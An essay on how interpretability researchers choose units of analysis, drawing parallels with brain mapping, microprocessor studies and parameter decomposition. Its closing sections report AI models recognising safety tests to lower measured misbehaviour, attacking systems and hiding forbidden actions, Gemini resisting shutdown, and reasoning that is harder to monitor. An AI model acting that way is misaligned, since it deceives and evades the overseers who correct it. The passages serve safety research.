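The effect of removing a part doesn't by itself show whether that part performed the task. A large effect may occur because the removal upset a different part that performs it, and a small effect because other parts took over. Brains can also have backups. *Methods matter*, a review of removal techniques, describes two brain areas that can each trigger eye movements. Permanently losing either one causes only a temporary problem, but losing both causes a lasting one. An experimenter who damaged only one area at a time could wrongly conclude that neither was important.

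The comparison between heads and birds has limits. GPT-2's weights are fixed, so its backup heads respond within a single run, whereas HVC took days to adjust. If an ablation disturbs later components in a network, they stay disturbed for as long as the ablation lasts. Researchers could retrain the network after removing a part and see whether the behaviour returned, but retraining would give the network practice that the birds did not have, so recovery could just mean that it had relearned the task.

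It is better to state what a part is supposed to do and predict which other quantities should change when it is removed, as Hu and colleagues recommend. In the finches, recordings from HVC provided this kind of check by showing that silencing Nif could disturb the song indirectly. The copying test for the name movers removed nothing and measured what the heads write, so compensation could not affect the result.

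### Dividing the weights themselves

Neuroscientists group patches of cortex by what they connect to, and some interpretability researchers now start from connections as well. In parameter decomposition, they divide the network's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix **W**, the table of numbers that turns one vector into another, as a sum of simple components:

**W** ≈ Σ **u**ᵢ**v**ᵢᵀ.

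Given an input **x**, component *i* contributes (**v**ᵢ · **x**)**u**ᵢ, so it responds to the direction **v**ᵢ and writes along the direction **u**ᵢ. There are endless ways to split a matrix into such components. For example, the matrix that leaves every two-number vector unchanged is the sum of one component for each axis, but it is also the sum of one component for each direction in any other perpendicular pair.

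Researchers therefore also require that the network needs only a few components for any given piece of text, and that removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, doesn't change the output. The second condition is meant to rule out invented components. Suppose someone split one mechanism into a copy for text about cats and a copy for text about dogs. Each copy would work alone, but with both switched on, the output would be twice as large as it should be.

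Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the original method needed too much computing power and was too sensitive to its settings. Their replacement worked on slightly larger models, but most of these were still toys. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They trained the decomposition against a program that searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary components to remove. About 10,000 components remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token.

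Many of these components span several attention heads. One pair made several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens, and removing one member of the pair weakened this behaviour in all of those heads. This is some of the best evidence that the head can be the wrong unit of analysis, because studying each head separately would have revealed several partial mechanisms where the weights appear to contain one shared mechanism.

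The decomposition is only approximate. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components rated necessary, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. A longer search also found sets of components rated unnecessary whose removal ruined the predictions.

The decomposition is also not unique. Two runs with different random seeds used rather different components. On average, the best match for a component's output direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.48, compared with 0.81 for a common method that decomposes activations. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, and they consider faithfulness to the network more important than agreement between runs. However, the number of components used hardly changed when the method had up to eight times as many available, which suggests that it doesn't keep splitting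 components the way sparse autoencoders split features.

In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models, but later results for their version of it are less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested it on one matrix each from two bigger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four texts that activated a component and one that belonged to another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% and 22% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Their own method, which ties each component to a latent in the activations, scored 62% and 57%. The comparison may be a little unfair to the earlier method, which its developers designed for whole models.

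Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the indirect-object circuit. They found that components in a duplicate-token head and an induction head feed an S-inhibition head, consistent with the 2022 account. Removing one pair of components from the S-inhibition head largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name. These results support the 2022 circuit and add detail to it, but they aren't an independent discovery, because the researchers already knew which heads to examine. For models with billions of parameters, they have so far published results only for single matrices.

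### Do downstream connections predict steering?

Connections can also help distinguish latents that look alike. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that are both active on the word "green". When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and suppressed the first latent, the answer changed from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the second had no effect. The first was connected to later latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green", while the second was connected to later latents for the number codes that represent colours in software. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed the second latent, the model gave the code for blue.

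To test the idea more widely, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar latents, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group from most to least likely to have changed the answer. On their scale, 0 means the right latent always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| What the model saw about each latent | Average rank of the right one |
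|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| The same texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The texts alone were barely better than guessing, which is a reason for caution about naming a latent by what activates it. Connections helped modestly, but Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and ten groups are too few to tell how large the benefit is in general. The result fits the idea that a part's role depends on its connections, but it doesn't show that connections determine one correct set of parts.

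### Algorithms that outlast their components

If several circuits fit equally well and different training runs give different components, the algorithm may be more stable than the components that implement it. Hu and colleagues cite *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) and a study by Merullo and others as evidence. In their summary, the algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even when the components changed. Two researchers who name different attention heads in two models could then both be right and still agree about the mechanism.

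Birdsong provides a partial parallel. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports an experiment that permanently silenced many inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then returned almost to their original form, although some of HVC's activity was still abnormal. A behaviour can therefore survive a lasting change in the neural activity that produces it. The experiment doesn't show that the algorithm stayed the same, since a different one might produce the same song.

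Descriptions of algorithms also tend to look stable because they leave so much out. "Find the names and output the one that isn't repeated" nearly restates the task, so almost any network that succeeds might seem to fit it. Mistakes provide a stricter test. A second "Mary" should confuse a network that relies on repetition, as it did GPT-2 small, but not one that relies on grammar. If larger models made the same mistake under the same conditions, that would be good evidence that they share the algorithm. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up. A small set of heads again had most of the direct influence on the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name, so the larger model may be doing something more complicated.

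## Which of neuroscience's responses work for neural networks?

Neuroscientists can measure the brain only roughly and can't rebuild it, and they developed their responses to rival maps under those limits. Neural networks are much easier to experiment on, so some of these responses may work better for them, while others may be less useful.

### How a network differs from a brain as an object of study

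Researchers who have a copy of a network can read all its weights and activations. So although noise, blurring and badly aligned brains explain some of the disagreement between brain maps, such measurement problems can't explain much of the disagreement between two ways of dividing the same network. That makes it easier to tell what kind of disagreement it is, but doesn't show which division to use. Researchers also have activations only for the texts they have run, and a component may do something different on other texts.

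Interventions in a neural network are exact and repeatable. A researcher can run the same text twice, changing one number in the second run, and every later difference between the runs must come from that change. A drug injected into a brain affects many cells, and its effects vary somewhat each time. A proposed unit is therefore much easier to test in a network. The result can still be hard to interpret, because the researcher has to choose what to put in the unit's place, and later components may compensate for the loss.

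Researchers can also retrain a network on the same data from a new random seed, whereas nobody can raise the same animal twice. If a unit appears in every copy, it probably depends on the data or the design rather than on the starting weights. If the copies differ, the researcher has several sets of units to explain instead of one.

Interpretability researchers can build test networks whose mechanisms they already know and check whether a method finds them. This may be their biggest advantage over neuroscientists, who almost never have a known answer to check against. But a method that passes may still fail on an ordinary network, whose mechanisms nobody designed.

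Regions are harder to match across networks than across brains, because most networks have no spatial layout to locate them by. The face area lies on the same fold of the brain in most people, so researchers know roughly where to look for it in someone new. The neurons in a transformer layer are in no particular order, and reordering them doesn't change the total they add to the residual stream. Neuron 500 in one network therefore has no special relation to neuron 500 in a copy trained from another seed. This doesn't matter within a single network, where every neuron has a fixed number and every direction has exact coordinates.

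### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Researchers can have full access to a system and still fail to find its parts. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads instructions from memory and carries them out with modules such as registers, which store numbers, and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

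Jonas and Kording's simulation tracked 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They used it to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they disabled one transistor at a time by fixing it in the "on" state and recorded whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
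| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total.)

No transistor is specific to a game, because each carries out a simple step that any program can use. Yet by the usual logic of such experiments, some of the 186 would count as Donkey Kong transistors. Suppose one of them helps to carry a digit in sums such as 8 + 8. If Donkey Kong is the only game that does such a sum while starting up, losing that transistor will stop only Donkey Kong.

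The other methods also found patterns that explained little. Some transistors' activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, but the five examples Jonas and Kording show had no direct part in setting that brightness. Another analysis tested which regions' activity predicted activity in other regions. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, another store for numbers, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A program summarised all the activity in six patterns, some of which followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing. Those signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip computes.

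Jonas and Kording give several reasons why full access was not enough. Each game uses many functions at once, so when disabling a transistor stops a game, the failure doesn't reveal which function the transistor served. Starting up three games also uses only some of the chip's functions. Most importantly, their methods were not aimed at finding the right kind of part. Someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for them.

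Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from chips to brains. A small team designed the chip with one type of transistor, whereas a brain has hundreds of types of neuron and can often compensate for damage. Brain areas may also be more specialised than parts of the chip, though Jonas and Kording suspect that this is partly an illusion. If brain areas are more specialised, it is more reasonable to study what each one responds to. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that engineers can describe a chip module by module, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's. A method might therefore fail on the chip only because it misses a kind of structure that brains don't have.

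Neural networks fall between the brain and the chip. They are as readable as the chip, but they learned their mechanisms in training, so there is no engineer's diagram. Researchers can avoid one weakness of the chip study by writing prompts that differ in a single respect, as Wang and colleagues did for the indirect-object circuit. But if they have no idea what the parts might be, they face much the same problem as someone who has recorded every transistor in a chip without knowing what an adder is.

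### The choice of unit as a hypothesis

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed a set of principles for getting from observations of a network to claims about its mechanisms. They number them from zero:

0. What researchers find depends partly on how they measure it. For example, pictures made to show what a network responds to can look convincing but have little to do with its computation.
1. The choice of unit is a hypothesis.
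2. A network may contain information that it doesn't use.
3. Showing that a part matters doesn't show what it does.
4. Knowing what each part does doesn't show how the parts work together.
5. Researchers should find out what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models, and then reconsider the unit they started with.

The principle about units addresses the common assumption that a behaviour is organised at whichever level, such as single neurons, has given good results. Hu and colleagues would have researchers say exactly what they are explaining and then check the neighbouring levels. If a single neuron seems to explain a behaviour, they should check whether the rest of the population can produce it without that neuron. If a pattern over many neurons seems to explain it, they should check whether a few of those neurons are enough.

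This takes little work in a network, because researchers can use one set of recorded activations to study neurons, heads and latents. In neuroscience, moving from cell structure to activity takes a new experiment. The principle would also have helped with the attention mechanism that Bushnaq and colleagues found spread over several heads. Someone who assumed that heads were the right units would have missed it.

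To illustrate principle 4, Hu and colleagues use a 2016 experiment by Nuo Li and others on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, the activity of neurons in a frontal area on both sides of the brain predicts the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, the activity changed but quickly recovered afterwards. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the wait ended. Both results were needed to show that each side can hold the plan by itself and restore it in the other. Researchers could test a group of attention heads and its backups in the same way.

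Hu and colleagues don't say how much contrary evidence should make a researcher give up a unit, and they report no trial in which following their principles led to better explanations. Still, the principles address the main gap in the chip study, because researchers who follow them have to guess what the parts are and then look for evidence against the guess.

### Agreement between kinds of evidence

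Glasser and colleagues required most of their borders to coincide with changes in at least two measurements of the cortex. The closest practice in interpretability is to accept a unit only if its activity fits the proposed description and intervening on it has the expected effect.

Activity alone is weak evidence. Hu and colleagues cite work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. In other work, a separate program's accuracy at reading a property from the activations was a poor guide to how much the model relied on that property. Combining sources of evidence seems to help, since downstream connections provided some information beyond the activating texts in Anthropic's test with similar latents.

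Intervening on a unit usually adds more evidence than reading the same activations in a second way. But combining an intervention with a recording can still mislead. A transistor's activity could track the brightness of the screen, and Donkey Kong could fail to run without it, even though the transistor is part of an adder. The researcher still needs a specific claim about what the unit does, and inputs that could prove the claim wrong.

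As in brain mapping, the rule can discard real units. A feature might be so rare that removing it hardly changes the network's average performance. It would fail the intervention test unless the researcher happened to include texts in which it occurs.

### Stability across seeds and across people

For a network, the closest equivalent of a probability map is the share of training runs in which a unit appears. The meaning of that share depends on what the researcher retrains. Retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same network tests the method, much as mapping one brain twice would, while retraining the network itself is like mapping a second brain.

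Mapping one network repeatedly does help, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable latents mattered more to the network's predictions. But all their autoencoders were trained on activations from a single GPT-2, and another GPT-2 might have different features.

A study of people suggests what to expect when the networks themselves differ. Petre, Lindquist and Wager, in *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026), used brain scans of 414 people to compare two things. One was the layout of each region, meaning where in it the various responses occur. The other was its representational geometry, meaning how much a person's activity patterns for different things differ from each other. An invented example with two places in the cortex, A and B, shows how people can differ in one and agree in the other:

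| | Person 1, activity at A and B | Person 2, activity at A and B |
|---|---|---|
| **Face** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Body** | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **House** | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

A localiser that compared faces with houses would put the face region at A in the first person and at B in the second. In both people, though, the face and body patterns are 1 apart, the body and house patterns are 5 apart, and the face and house patterns are about 5.7 apart.

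Petre and colleagues found something similar in higher-order cortex, the regions furthest from the senses and from movement. The geometry there was alike from person to person, although the layouts varied a lot. Layout and geometry varied together only where the brain's structure imposes strong constraints, as in the heavily myelinated sensory and motor areas. They describe a parallel in artificial networks, which start with random layouts but learn similar representations if the architecture leaves them enough freedom. Among the 394 twins they studied, geometry was less heritable than layout and was sensitive to the environment people grew up in.

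This gives some reason to hope that findings will carry over from one network to another, but it doesn't help with choosing units. If all the distances match, some combination of rotation, reflection and shift will turn one person's patterns into the other's, so the geometry doesn't show which axes are special. Two networks could have identical geometry without any neuron in one matching a neuron in the other, and in a layer of artificial neurons the axes do affect the computation. Representational geometry describes well what a layer distinguishes, but not how the layer does so.

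### Continuous descriptions

Brain researchers can replace borders with gradients. In networks, the nearest equivalents are subspaces and directions along which the activations vary. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes an example from a project led by Christina Lu. The team began with a vague question about what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. After a month or two of trying things, they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to this character. They could then test, for example, whether holding the model at a high value along this direction makes it harder to trick into breaking its rules.

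Smoothing can produce false gradients in brain scans by blending neighbouring points, but the neurons in a transformer layer have no neighbours to blend. However, any varied set of activations has a main direction of variation, whether or not the network uses it. The summary patterns found in the chip matched real signals but explained very little. A direction therefore needs the same kind of intervention test as a neuron or a latent.

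Continuous descriptions are most useful where separate units are unstable, as with the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues could reproduce only as a subspace. But these descriptions are vague. That subspace, for example, took up more than half of the available dimensions.

### Correspondence between schemes

Calculating how rival schemes overlap works better inside one network than in the brain. Two dictionaries for the same layer describe the same vectors, so researchers can compare their latents exactly, without aligning them first. They can also move latents from one dictionary to the other, as Leask and colleagues did, to learn more than how much the two overlap.

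Comparing two networks is harder, because neither their neurons nor the directions in their residual streams line up. Researchers can run the same texts through both networks and pair the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly. But every neuron will have a best match, even if the networks have nothing in common, so researchers need to know how good the matches would be by chance. Networks with random weights could provide that baseline. Comparing representational geometry avoids the pairing, but it leaves out the individual units.

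None of this settles which scheme is better. If one latent in a dictionary corresponds to three in another, the match is equally consistent with the network using the one or the three. Researchers can test this by intervening on the network, which neuroscientists can seldom do with two overlapping regions of the human brain.

### Units chosen for a purpose

Haueis and Margulies judge a unit by how well it serves a stated goal, and sparse autoencoders have had a fairly thorough trial of this kind. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping for a readable description of any activation. At first the team measured progress by how accurately a dictionary rebuilt the activations with a given number of active latents. They later decided that this had taught them little, because they couldn't say what a smaller error was good for. They learned far more by giving the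 dictionaries specific jobs:

- Classifying text unlike the training examples. The team expected classifiers built from a few latents to hold up better than ordinary ones, and for the most part they did not.
- Removing knowledge from a model. The results were similarly poor.
- Finding things nobody had thought to look for. Here the dictionaries did well. For example, they revealed latents that are active when the model knows facts about the person or thing in the text.

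The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are useful for exploration, but that a researcher who already knows what to study does better to build a data set about it. A test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this conclusion. Its rate of misbehaviour in one set of safety tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction for this came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

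Haueis and Margulies's argument requires fixing the purpose in advance, but Google DeepMind allows researchers on exploratory projects to choose a task afterwards to suit what they have found, provided that the test doesn't rely only on interpretability concepts. The task can also be a poor stand-in for the real goal. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now".

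### Why two leading teams changed direction

The December 2025 post, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, announced a broader change in the team's work, from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. Nanda's hopes for full reverse-engineering had faded earlier. In July 2025, Nanda told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still be a real help, alongside other methods.

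Nanda and colleagues give several reasons for moving away from full reverse-engineering. Newer models behave in ways worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested. Progress on reverse-engineering had disappointed them, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that use tools and reason at length. They now think the best argument is that the new approach seems to have more impact. The obstacles they list to the old goal include superposition, the persistent errors of learned dictionaries, and self-repair (the tendency of later components to compensate for an ablation). All three make units harder to find or test, but they don't list disagreement about which units are right.

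Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at different levels of abstraction.

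Lindsey's first reasons concern present needs. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. This is also becoming harder to learn from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

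Neither team presents its decision as settling which units are natural. Lindsey and Nanda both knew about the problem, because they had helped write the 2025 agenda in which Sharkey and colleagues asked how to divide a network into its natural units.

Lindsey's second reason also weakens part of Google DeepMind's case. When Nanda and colleagues studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, they read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They didn't need to identify any units inside the model, but their method will work less well on models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

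### The case for a full decomposition

Google DeepMind calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't ask everyone to stop working on it. It accepts that the approach might work with more time, but wants to judge it by its results on practical tasks. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the field still had the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers in 2025.

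Answering some safety questions requires a nearly complete account of the network. Finding a mechanism for deceiving people is enough to show that a model has one, but to show that it has none, a researcher has to rule it out everywhere. A decomposition that covers 95% of the computation leaves 5% where the mechanism could be. Subtracting a direction for "being tested" helps only if someone already suspects that the model recognises tests. testingthewaters recalls that one of the original hopes for reverse-engineering was to anticipate the safety problems of models that did not yet exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has likewise argued for understanding the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

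Judging this work by short-term tasks may prevent it from getting that far. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that ignore a model's insides. If both compete on the same tasks, the work that scores well will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, least of all within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. A third, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable.

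The Newton and Darwin argument shows that fundamental work can prove useful without a plan, but not that this work will. Findings since the post are better evidence of whether it will. In October 2026, Cammarata reported readable neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If that finding is correct, superposition is a smaller obstacle than Nanda and colleagues believed, but self-repair and the number of neurons involved in each prediction would still be obstacles.

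Part of the difficulty may also be conceptual. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to explain how training produces circuits and found that the answer depended on what a circuit is. The author concluded that this question is the main problem and not a detail to fill in later. Jonas and Kording similarly said that better theories would have helped most with understanding the chip. A team that works only on urgent tasks has little reason to develop such theories.

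Researchers should be able to test whether a decomposition is complete enough to be worth the effort. Google DeepMind describes an exercise in which Marks and others trained a hidden goal into a model and asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. Success shows that a method can detect something that is there. In a harder version, some models would have no hidden goal, and the researchers would have to identify those too. If a full decomposition helped them identify these models more reliably than simple directions or written reasoning did, it would pass the kind of practical test that Google DeepMind wants, on a question where completeness matters.
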